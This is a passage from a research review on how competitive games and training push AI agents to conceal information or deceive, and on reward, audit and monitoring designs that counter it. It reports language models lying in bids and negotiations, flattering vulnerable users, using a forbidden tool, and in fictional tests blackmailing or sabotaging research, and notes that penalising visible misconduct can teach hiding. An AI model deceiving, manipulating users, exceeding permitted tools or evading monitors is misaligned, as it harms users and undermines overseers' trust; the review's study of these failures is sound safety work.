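In the experiment, recipients could broadcast a message about each donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. In the version with no fixed end, six of the eight language models never donated without these messages, while GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With the messages, the eight models donated between 60% and 100% of the time. When the game had a known end, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with the messages, as backward induction predicts, but some chat models kept donating.

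The main results measure donations, so high scores don't show that the gossip was true. A recipient in this game also had little reason to lie, because it would never meet the donor again and gained no points by harming the donor's reputation. Agents competing for a fixed prize would have a reason to lie, and their gossip might be no more reliable than any other unverified claim from an opponent.

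Two further tests address honesty more directly. In one, Zhu and colleagues added a pair of agents that never donated, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models' regular agents still earned more than this pair because they checked the gossip against their own experience. In the other, donors could report on themselves. The strong reasoning models mostly donated and reported it truthfully, while some weaker models refused to donate but claimed they had, which lowered their own long-run payoffs. This second result is better evidence that reputation can deter lying, though each donor made only a few decisions per game.

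Silence didn't protect a selfish agent either. When the researchers added an agent that never donated and never spoke, the others gave to it less and less as they gained experience of it and heard complaints about it. But in this game, the recipient always saw whether the donor gave. When a scout keeps quiet about food, no other agent sees what it withheld, so the others may not gossip about it.

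### Punishing broken agreements

Losing future trust may be too small a penalty to deter lying. If the scout at the start of this section has only an even chance of another round, future trust is worth 1 unit to it, less than the 4 extra units it would gain by lying. An additional fine of 3 units would remove the temptation if the partner caught every lie, but the fine would have to be 7 units if the partner caught only half.

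Early evidence that punishment helps comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then move simultaneously. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave artificial players a way to agree on joint plans. Those players beat others that couldn't negotiate, but they were vulnerable to partners that made agreements and broke them. When the players were inclined to punish partners for breaking agreements, breaking them became much less advantageous. The experiment measures promise-keeping, which is closer to honesty than donations are, but it doesn't cover a player that makes no promise and withholds what it knows.

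The more recent promise games do not settle how well language agents punish without being designed to. Llama detected its dining companions' lies but kept ordering the cheap meal, whereas the agents in the donation game withheld help from a persistent defector. To deter lying, an agent may need both a record of past conduct and a response that makes the liar worse off.

Punishment also requires the victim to notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver in their bargaining game an alarm that compared the sender's offers and the receiver's income with what each type of sender the receiver knew would produce. If no type fitted, the receiver permanently stopped accepting offers, which left both sides with nothing. The deceptive sender still posed as a random sender, but because it could predict this response, it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's income plausible.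 The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

The alarm limited the damage without making the sender honest. It also had to be sensitive enough to catch a clever impostor without cutting off a harmless partner. At the strictest settings, the receiver cut off senders that really were random and lost most of what it could have earned from them.

### Why reciprocity rarely evolves

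Even where a strategy based on past conduct would succeed, agents that change in small steps may never find it. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, André and Nolfi (2016) evolved simulated robots that foraged in pairs. When a robot occasionally got stuck, its partner could free it five times faster than it would get free alone, but lost foraging time by helping. Clones evolved to help each other but unrelated robots did not, a result similar to that for the signalling robots in Lausanne.

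André and Nolfi then gave unrelated robots an input that recorded how often their partner had helped them. Each pair stayed together throughout a trial, so a robot didn't have to recognise its partner. After 2,000 generations in ten separate runs, helping remained rare and did not depend on the partner's record.

The robots could reciprocate, and doing so could benefit them. When the researchers rewarded reciprocity directly, they bred robots that helped helpful partners and ignored the rest. When they added about one such robot per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs. But turning a selfish robot into an efficient reciprocator took at least 15 separate changes to its 182 connections. Robots with only some of these changes helped clumsily, collided with their partners or neglected their own foraging. Since hardly any other robots reciprocated, they got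 nothing in return, and selection removed them before the remaining changes could accumulate.

Starting with robots that always helped did not solve the problem, because selection eliminated the helping before it could become conditional. These results concern helping, not honesty, and come from one kind of controller, but a reputation for honesty is hard to establish for a similar reason. A sender gains by telling the truth only if receivers already treat honest and dishonest senders differently, and receivers gain by keeping track only if senders already differ. The Lausanne robots could not develop such reputations, because a robot saw only how much blue light came from each direction and could not tell which companion had misled it before.

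Language agents don't face this obstacle in the same form, because they learn from human writing, which contains many examples of trust, grudges and revenge. The models in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated from the first round without any training in the game. It is less clear whether learning from this writing makes them honest when lying would benefit them, since it also contains many examples of people who earn trust in order to betray it.

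## How training strengthens concealment and whether it carries over

Most of the language agents described so far were not trained on the games they played. Their behaviour shows what a model may do when a game rewards concealment. It does not show what happens when a developer trains the model on that game or how the trained model then behaves elsewhere, and each of those questions needs separate evidence.

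| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model can conceal when a game rewards it | More concealment than in a version of the game that gives the model no reason to hide anything |
| Training on the game makes it conceal more | The same model before and after training, and a copy with as much training but no reward that favours concealment |
| The habit appears in other tasks | The same comparisons, made on tasks outside the game |

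The second copy matters because any further training can change how a model talks. If training shortens a model's answers, for example, those answers may leave out more information even though the training never rewarded hiding it.

### How a small advantage grows

A training rule can favour silence even if it contains no term for honesty or information. Suppose a forager that finds food stays silent with probability *p* and otherwise calls a companion. Silence earns it 1.05 units and a call earns 1.00, because the companion eats a little of the food. Training adjusts a single number θ, which sets the probability:

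*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>)

A *policy-gradient* rule makes an action more likely if its reward was above average and less likely if it was below. With a learning rate of 1, θ changes by (reward − average) × (1 − *p*) after silence and by (reward − average) × (−*p*) after a call.

Suppose the forager starts out silent about 10% of its finds, so its average reward is 1.005. Silence earns 0.045 more than that and raises θ by 0.0405. A call earns 0.005 less than average, so the rule makes calling slightly less likely, which raises θ by 0.0005. Weighted by how often each happens, the average increase is 0.0045. For any *p*, it is

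0.05 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

This effect is tiny but always positive. The forager is silent on about half of its finds after roughly 270 updates and on about 90% after 530. Selection can also strengthen concealment in a population, as it did when the Lausanne robots evolved to stay dark near food.

The growth of concealment depends heavily on how often the agent conceals at the start of training. A forager that begins by hiding 1% of its finds needs about 2,400 updates to reach 90%, and one that never stays silent doesn't learn that silence would increase its reward. Earlier training that makes a behaviour rare can therefore delay or prevent its growth.

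Some training methods also magnify small advantages. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If four silent attempts earn 1.05 and four others earn 1.00, the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1, the same as if silence had earned 5 units more. In a real game, luck also affects the rewards and can outweigh such a small difference.

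### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In the Bidding Arena, the simulation in *Evolving Deception*, agents adapted to competition without any change to their weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could build it for $3,500 but needed 21 days. The other could build it in 10 days but needed at least $6,500. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o compared their statements with their true costs and abilities.

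The six bidding models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the prompt didn't mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single bids contained a falsehood, depending on the model. When it permitted deception, the range was 90% to 98%. These models can mislead, but every version of the contest rewarded it, so the rates don't isolate the effect of competition. The audit also missed omissions, such as a bidder leaving out its 21 days.

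In the adaptive version, an agent learned whether it had won, wrote down why, and revised its own instructions once. The table gives averages for the six models when the prompt didn't mention deception and the agents reflected without guidance.

| | Before reflection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
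| Turns with a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

When the prompt permitted deception, the share of turns with a falsehood rose from 67% to 76%. On this measure, the difference between the two prompts narrowed from 18 percentage points to 13, although the paper claims that reflection removed it.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The "before" figures come from single bids, which have only one turn, so the share of sessions with a falsehood should equal the share of turns with one, but the first is 88% and the second is 48%. The client had instructions to choose one of the two bidders, yet in single bids the two together won only about 8% of contracts. The agents reflected on five-round sessions. If the "after" figures come from such sessions, the change of format could explain part of the jump in wins.

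The researchers compared three kinds of reflection using three models and ten scenarios, with deception permitted throughout. In neutral reflection, agents considered only how to do better, and Gemini and Qwen ended up making false claims in 82% of their turns. In honesty-guided reflection, agents received a note with instructions not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. False claims appeared in about 40% of turns, and Gemini won every contract. In deception-guided reflection, agents received a note encouraging deceptive tactics. Kimi won 90% of its contracts and made false claims in 70% of its turns.

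However, the honesty-guided agents still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 per session, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. Kimi made 5.5 on the deception-guided path. The measure counts distinct false claims, although the paper interprets the high figure as a sign that honest bidding takes more rhetorical effort. The note apparently led these agents to make more false claims in fewer turns.

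This also weakens the paper's conclusion that deception generalises better than honesty. In nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67% with its honesty-guided one. Agents that had not adapted won 11% to 22%. But the new scenarios were also bidding contests, so they can't show whether deception would carry over to a different kind of task.

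The paper calls deception "evolutionarily stable", which would mean that a few honest bidders could not displace a population of deceptive ones. Revising one agent's instructions once can't show that. The agent's weights never changed, so it would return to its earlier behavior if its old instructions were restored.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did train model weights. Their buyer and seller agents negotiated over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Both sides sent a message and a price in each of up to six rounds, and they traded at the midpoint of their prices once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. A language model rated each agent's honesty about its own price limit from 0 to 4. Outright lying scored 0, misleading with technically true statements scored 1, and withholding information without lying scored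 2.

Before training, five recent models had average scores between 0.96 and 1.81 when they had something to hide, so they often did more than keep quiet. This brought them little benefit. As a seller that knew both price limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 29% of the gains from trade, while the buyer, which knew only its own limit, got 70%.

In several training set-ups, reinforcement learning with profit as the reward made the agents better bargainers and less honest. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the agents became more aggressive and the two sides earned less in total. Every deal in this game yields the full gains from trade, so the lower total means more negotiations failed.

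This is good evidence that training can strengthen deception without rewarding it directly. It is weaker evidence about concealment, because an agent that replaced misleading claims with silence would score as more honest on this scale. The fall in honesty therefore probably reflects more misdirection.

### Training for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign speeches for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model on the version the majority preferred and discarded the other. *Text feedback* also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. The prompts asked the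 models to stay faithful to their source material.

The table shows the results of text feedback on 1,024 new items per task. A gain of 5 points means the trained model beat its original version 55% of the time. "Misleading" means misrepresentation in the sales pitches and, in the speeches and posts, numbers that don't appear in the source.

| | Gain in wins | Misleading before | Misleading after |
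|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content rose in five of the six cases. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where invented numbers nearly tripled. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which won more often while containing fewer invented numbers, so messages can be popular without being less accurate.

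The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look steeper than this. They are relative changes, so an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to 13 appears as 40%. The abstract also pairs results from different training runs, a 6.3% increase in sales from rejection fine-tuning of Llama and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose 5.7%.

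The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average, and populist language in speeches rose by 19%. Invented numbers in speeches did not change on average, and unsafe advice in posts fell slightly. The gain in persuasiveness is better supported, since human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

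This is moderate evidence that training on popularity can make a model more misleading. The experiment included no copies of the model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the rise may come from further training of any kind. The tests also did not look for omissions, such as a pitch that leaves out a product's main fault.

### Why the same reward can have opposite effects

In the forager example, a behaviour that is very rare at the start may take a long time to grow. Safety training could similarly protect a model by making harmful responses rare before reinforcement learning begins. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) looked for this protection in 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

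The models chatted with simulated users, and the reward was each user's predicted satisfaction. Half the users preferred encouragement or agreement even when it was bad for them. When an aspiring fashion model asked about taking up smoking to stay thin, one chatbot replied, "Go for it!" The researchers measured how much more a chatbot exploited these users than the more cautious ones. This behaviour is closer to flattery than to concealment, but the training problem is similar because the reward can favour a harmful response without explicitly specifying it.

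| | What the chatbot did | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | Counselled users with ongoing problems | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | Advised users about harmful things they had not yet tried | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Discussed politics with users of different views | +0.72 |

Larger models therefore exploited users less in Therapy Talk and more in the other two environments. To find out why, the researchers gradually made Action Advice more like Therapy Talk. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation between model size and exploitation. The correlation came close to the negative one in Therapy Talk only after they also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the difference in writing style that had given those users away. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings, but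 they are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval.

The evidence about safety training is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models that had not been through the usual tuning for chat and safety. In Therapy Talk, these models exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, and much more than chat models of their own size. This supports the view that the tuning is protective, but it doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of the tuning. The effect of model size reverses between environments, but that doesn't show that safety training made any model worse.

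Testing a model before reinforcement learning did not show how much it would exploit users afterwards. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all began without any measurable exploitation in Therapy Talk, but the 4-billion model eventually exploited users more than the two smallest models did. One possible reason, suggested by the forager example, is that a behaviour with a 1% chance of appearing in each response will be absent from 100 sampled responses more than a third of the time, but can still appear during training and be reinforced.

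### Whether the habit appears elsewhere

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether zero-sum training makes a model less honest in other tasks. Such a test would train some copies of a model on a competitive goal and others on a shared goal for the same length of time, then compare their honesty on other tasks. Transfer is plausible because self-play on zero-sum games can improve a model's reasoning on other problems, but that is weak evidence about honesty.

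The closest experiment is in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games. The model first learned to imitate winning moves by stronger models. It then trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded winning, playing both the hidden side and the side trying to expose hidden players.

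The researchers then gave the model 290 conversations from a test called AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide something unwelcome from a user, such as a faulty zip on a product.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates | After 240 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 15.5% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 23.9% |
| Concealing or vague | 22.4% | 27.2% | 39.1% | 45.3% |
| Outright false | 62.1% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

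Reinforcement learning on the games mainly replaced lies with concealment. Between the end of imitation and the last update, outright falsehoods fell by 16 points and concealing or vague answers rose by 18, while the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. A test that counted only false statements would have shown a large improvement in honesty.

The model's play changed in a similar way. Over the same period, hidden players went from making statements they knew to be false in 13% of their speeches to 7%, not counting one game whose rules made such statements routine. They went from accusing players they knew to be innocent in 22% of speeches to 40%. Other players could check a factual claim against the record of the game, but they couldn't disprove a suspicion. This may also explain why training affected Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining agents differently, since the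 agents' opponents couldn't check a claim about a price limit.

The similarity makes it plausible that the model carried a habit over from the games, but the experiment can't confirm this because it included no copy trained on a cooperative game, and the results in the table come from one training run. The games also rewarded openness from players on the other side. In Werewolves, for example, the player who can inspect others announced its findings in 63% of its speeches after 180 updates, up from 35%. The trained assistant also did nothing on about 4% of its turns in the AI-LieDar conversations, compared with 0.1% after imitation, which may have added to the concealment.

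Skill at hiding did not carry over to a new opponent. Over 180 updates, the hidden side's win rate rose from 52% to 74% against the model it trained with but stayed at 37.5% against an unfamiliar model. The side that looked for hidden players improved against both.

Models may also fail to learn deception from a game that rewards it. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for the final result in six hidden-role games, and most showed no steady improvement. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. The final result depends on many statements and on the other players, so it is a poor guide to which statements helped. The model trained by He and colleagues may have done better because it began by imitating winners and played each starting position eight times,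 which made it easier to separate good play from luck.

Other kinds of training do seem to spread dishonesty. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), adding as little as 1% misaligned examples to ordinary training data produced dishonest behaviour. Neither result comes from a zero-sum game, but both make it risky to assume that bad behaviour learned in one task will stay in that task.

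Good behavior learned in training can also stay limited to situations like those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time.

| Further training | Harmful actions in the tests |
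|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of refusing in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples with better explanations of the model's values | 3% |
| A larger set of such examples (85 million tokens, or pieces of text) | 1% |

Training on data so similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. In another dataset, the model gave thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. With only 3 million tokens, this dataset improved the test scores as much as the largest set of dilemmas did, and the trained model also did better in the audits. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. The rate of harmful actions was 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

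By analogy, a model that learns only that silence is rewarded in one game might stay silent only in that game, while one that learns a general reason for hiding things might apply it more widely. This is speculative, because Kutasov and colleagues were teaching good behaviour, and the kinds of data they compared differed in more than the reasons included in them. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

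## Designing environments for training agents

Kutasov and colleagues changed what their model learned from. A developer can also change the environment so that an agent that hides information earns less than one that shares it. Each change has a drawback, and much of the evidence comes from agents that researchers tested but did not train in the changed environment.

### Rewarding the group as well as the individual

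Giving an agent part of its companions' reward raises *w*, the weight it puts on their payoffs. Suppose a share *s* of each agent's reward is the group's average score, and the rest is its own score. In a pair, an agent's own food then counts for 1 − *s*/2 and its companion's for *s*/2. In the earlier foraging example, the finder lost 1 unit by calling and its companion gained 4, so calling was worthwhile once *w* exceeded 0.25. This requires *s* to exceed 0.4. In a group of ten where the call still helps only one companion, *s* has to exceed 0.77, because the average spreads the companion's gain over ten agents.

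The evidence is strongest for giving agents a common interest, because robots, trained negotiators and language agents were all more forthcoming when they had one.

Sharing rewards weakens each agent's motivation to act. Suppose that searching a corner finds 1 unit of food on average and lowers the searcher's own reward by 0.2. If ten agents share all food equally, the searcher gets only 0.1 from the find, so it stays put and lets the others search. If they share 77% of the food equally (*s* = 0.77) and the searcher keeps the rest, it gets 0.31, and searching is still worthwhile. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a similar mixture for pairs of agents, with weights of 0.5 on the team's success, 0.35 on the agent's local correctness and 0.15 on final correctness.

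A shared reward gives agents a reason to be honest with each other but not with anyone else, and it may give them a joint reason to mislead outsiders. The models that Zeng and Rudzicz tested readily accepted secret channels even without a shared reward. The reward of an agent that checks the others should therefore not depend on their success.

### Removing needless crowding

An agent that finds a food patch has no reason to hide it if newcomers take nothing from that agent. Some scarcity is part of the task, but some is an accident of the simulator or the scoring. For example, a food source might have room for only eight of ten robots. A bonus for the best agent in each group also creates scarcity, because only one agent can win it even when all of them could do the work well. Scoring each agent against a fixed standard would remove that conflict without changing the task.

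Making enough room at the food for every agent is easy to try, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Lausanne team never varied how much room there was at the food, and scarcity has had mixed effects on language agents. Making room also leaves a purely selfish agent indifferent between calling and staying silent, so it needs a small share of the group's reward to give it a reason to call. Agents trained only with plentiful resources also get no practice at sharing when something runs short.

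### Checking reports afterwards

A simulator holds the true state of the world, so a developer can check each agent's reports against it. Theory suggests that such checks could support substantial cooperation. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (2026) finds that self-interested agents testing options with unknown payoffs can keep exploring for one another's benefit, even when control over information is the only incentive. The model assumes that agents can verify the signals, and leaves open what happens if they can misreport them.

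*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* tests such checks in training. A second language model reads the full record of what an agent did and earns reward for exposing deception. It has to quote the suspect behaviour and the evidence. If a fixed verifier confirms that both quotations appear in the record and that the evidence supports the accusation, it deducts a penalty from the agent's reward. The paper proves that every equilibrium is honest if the verifier is perfect and the expected penalty exceeds the agent's gain from deceiving.

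The researchers started with agents already trained only for task success. In one task, a user questioned agents playing professionals who had made a mistake or were pursuing a hidden aim. In the other, agents answered questions by searching, and they also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the answers.

| Trained for success alone → trained with the monitor | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
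|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play: deception | 93% → 6% | 77% → 9% | 31% → 7% |
| Role-play: score from the reward model | 1.80 → −0.15 | 2.38 → −0.90 | 3.16 → 2.41 |
| Search: use of the forbidden tool | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Search: success without the tool | 0% → 38% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 47% |

The effects are large across three models, which makes this the best-supported change for agents in training. In role-play, training for success led to deception rates of 31% to 93% (first row), not the nearly 100% that the paper states for every task.

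Checking needs a complete record, a second model to act as monitor, and a reliable verifier. Without the test that quotations appear in the record, the verifier accepted 51% of unfounded charges, and the search agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. The monitor can be fairly small. In role-play, a 3-billion-parameter monitor held the 8-billion-parameter agent's deception to 6%, but it had to learn along with the agent. With an untrained monitor, deception ranged from 22% to 97%. Penalising visible signs of misconduct can teach an agent to hide it.

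### A tender with audits

A simulated tender shows how large a penalty has to be to deter bidders from overstating their capacity. Two bidders compete to supply a buyer. Each can deliver either 60 or 100 units a week, with equal probability, and knows only its own capacity. The buyer picks the bidder that reports more and tosses a coin if the reports match. The winner earns 9, or 7 if it overstated its capacity and has to spend 2 on subcontractors.

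A bidder that can deliver 60 does better by overstating when its rival reports honestly. If it tells the truth, it wins only when the rival is also weak and the coin toss goes its way. That happens a quarter of the time, so it expects 2.25. If it claims 100, it wins three quarters of the time and expects 5.25. If both bidders overstate, the buyer learns nothing from the reports, and in a quarter of tenders it gets the weaker bidder even though a stronger one was available.

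Now let the buyer audit the winner with probability *p* and fine it *F* if it overstated. Against an honest rival, honesty pays when

¾ × (7 − *pF*) ≤ 9/4

so *pF* must be at least 4. If the rival always claims 100, however, an honest weak bidder never wins. Overstating then pays until the expected fine uses up the whole profit, so *pF* must be at least 7.

| Chance of an audit | Fine needed against an honest rival | Fine needed against a rival that always claims 100 |
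|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 8 | 14 |
| 20% | 20 | 35 |
| 1% | 400 | 700 |

When the expected fine *pF* is between 4 and 7, honesty and overstating are both stable, and training may end at either one depending on where it started. A developer could begin with an expected fine above 7 and lower it once the bidders have become honest.

The rows of the table are equivalent for a bidder that knows the odds, but not for one that learns by trial and error. If a bidder wins ten contracts by overstating, it has an 11% chance of escaping every audit when *p* is 20%, and a 90% chance when *p* is 1%. Bidders should therefore learn more reliably from frequent audits with moderate fines than from rare audits with huge fines.

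A bidder might also leave its capacity blank. If the buyer fines only false figures and treats a blank as average, the bidder can mislead the buyer this way without risking a fine. Treating a blank as 60 removes the advantage. In the Bidding Arena, by contrast, the auditor recorded false claims but had no effect on who won or what they earned, so it gave bidders no incentive to be truthful.

### Keeping identities and leaving endings unknown

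Instead of imposing the fine, the buyer can keep a record of past conduct and permanently exclude any bidder it catches overstating. When all bidders are honest, each earns an average of 4.5 per tender. If the probability of another tender is always 0.9, exclusion costs a bidder 40.5 in expected future earnings. Auditing 10% of winners is then enough to make honesty more profitable than overstating when the rival is honest. If the probability is 0.5, exclusion costs only 4.5, and the buyer has to audit 89% of winners.

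*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* gives a working example of such a record. Its simulated customer goes through fourteen consecutive cases with the same agent and keeps its memory and level of trust between cases. Catching a false claim lowers that trust more than anything else, and clean rounds restore it gradually. For a record like this to affect training, the agent's reward has to cover the whole series, because an agent that maximises its reward within each case has no incentive to consider what the customer will believe in the next one.

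The evidence that records make agents honest is mixed. In the repeated promise games of Shi and colleagues, announcements often became more honest, but sometimes only because agents began to announce their selfish moves. Records can also help an exploiter pick out trusting partners, expose agents to a way of cheating that they then copy, and lead agents to punish an honest mistake long after it happened.

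A record also stops influencing agents in a last round that they can foresee. Leaving the number of rounds out of the prompt may be enough for a model that plays once, but not in training, where an agent that plays thousands of ten-round games can learn that they end after ten. The developer has to end each game at random, with the same chance of stopping after every round.

Random game lengths make training less predictable. With a 90% chance of continuing after each round, games last ten rounds on average, but 12% last more than twenty, so rewards vary more and some games take much longer to run. Capping the length would give games that reach the cap a known last round again. The theory behind random endings is strong, but direct evidence of their effect on honesty is missing.

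### Scoring omissions without punishing discretion

If training penalizes false statements but not silence, an agent can avoid the penalty by saying less. To score omissions, a developer needs a standard for what the agent should have said. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a "truthful sufficient report" as one that preserves all the task-relevant information the agent observed. A report that falls short of this standard counts as strategic if the shortfall benefits the agent but does not benefit the system as a whole.

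Scoring omissions is feasible in a simulator with a known state. If a scout saw water and an approaching drought but reported only the water, the score can record one fact reported and one withheld. In open conversation, somebody has to decide which facts were relevant, and agents may respond to a penalty for omissions by reporting everything at length.

Some silence is also legitimate. In *Strategic Communication under Threat* (2025), a pursuer hunting an evader can communicate to learn more, but this may expose the pursuer. It learned to query when it was uncertain and stay silent when it was confident. In the last phase of training, it won more than 60% of its games while its rate of communication stayed near 15%. A rule that penalised every silence would have discouraged this strategy. A bidder likewise has good reason to hide its costs from a rival, but not to hide its capacity from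 the buyer.

The standard therefore has to specify who is entitled to know what, and it needs test cases in which withholding is right. In 48 of the 112 cases in the customer-service benchmark just described, for example, the agent should refuse the requested remedy because the customer isn't owed it. An agent that passes the other 64 by granting every request would fail these.

### Training on the listener's beliefs

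A developer can also make the reward depend directly on how the agent affects the listener's beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B playing a seller who tries to bring a buyer to a house showing. Their reward included belief misalignment, their measure of how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. They trained over whole conversations because a false impression can build up across several turns.

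| | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning to reduce misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning cut misalignment by 77.6% relative to the instruction-tuned version. The average task reward fell by a quarter, although the paper reports no significant sacrifice in performance. Supervised training on filtered dialogues halved misalignment and left the reward almost unchanged, so it may be the better choice where sales matter. Prompting models to be truthful was less dependable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model given such a prompt still scored 0.75.

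The results are promising but narrow, because training and testing used the same kind of conversation with a naive simulated buyer. A language model estimated the buyer's beliefs in both, so some of the improvement may come from fitting that model's estimates.

Results from training on the customer-service benchmark support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced lying when agents had an incentive to lie, while none of the rewards that favoured the company increased it by more than chance variation. In the bargaining experiment of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, by contrast, training for profit did make agents less honest, so a commercial reward doesn't always reduce honesty.

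An agent trained to be honest may still lose to one that isn't. The reward model gave the monitored role-players lower scores because they admitted their mistakes. When El and Zou trained models to write persuasive messages, the messages usually became both more successful and more misleading. In the tender, an honest weak bidder never beats a rival that always claims 100. This is a reason to change the payoffs for every agent, because training one agent to accept losses leaves its dishonest rivals in place. It is also a reason to train receivers to doubt what they hear, a skill that carried over to an unfamiliar opponent in He and colleagues' hidden-role games.

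### What competition adds to training

The simplest way to remove the incentive to conceal would be to stop training agents on zero-sum games, but developers have a reason to keep using them because they can improve a model's reasoning. The rules determine the winner, so nobody has to write problems or mark answers, and a model that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides and was rewarded only for the result. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0% to 44.5% after training on all three games, and to 43.4% after training on Kuhn poker alone. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model scored 39.7%. Models that had already had more training gained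 less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write more games within three fixed templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting with hidden cards and negotiating with private values. A second model wrote each game again from its description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions disagreed. With the three original games, this gave 29 families and 336 variants. The models being trained first imitated a larger model's play, then played against themselves. The table gives average scores on 13 reasoning tests.

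| | Before training | Imitating non-game reasoning | Imitating play | Imitating play, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points, and similar training on ordinary reasoning problems did nearly as well on three models and better on the fourth. These results support zero-sum play, but less strongly than the headline gains suggest. They also provide little evidence about the effect of competition itself, because neither team trained a comparison group on cooperative games, which Liu and colleagues name as future work.

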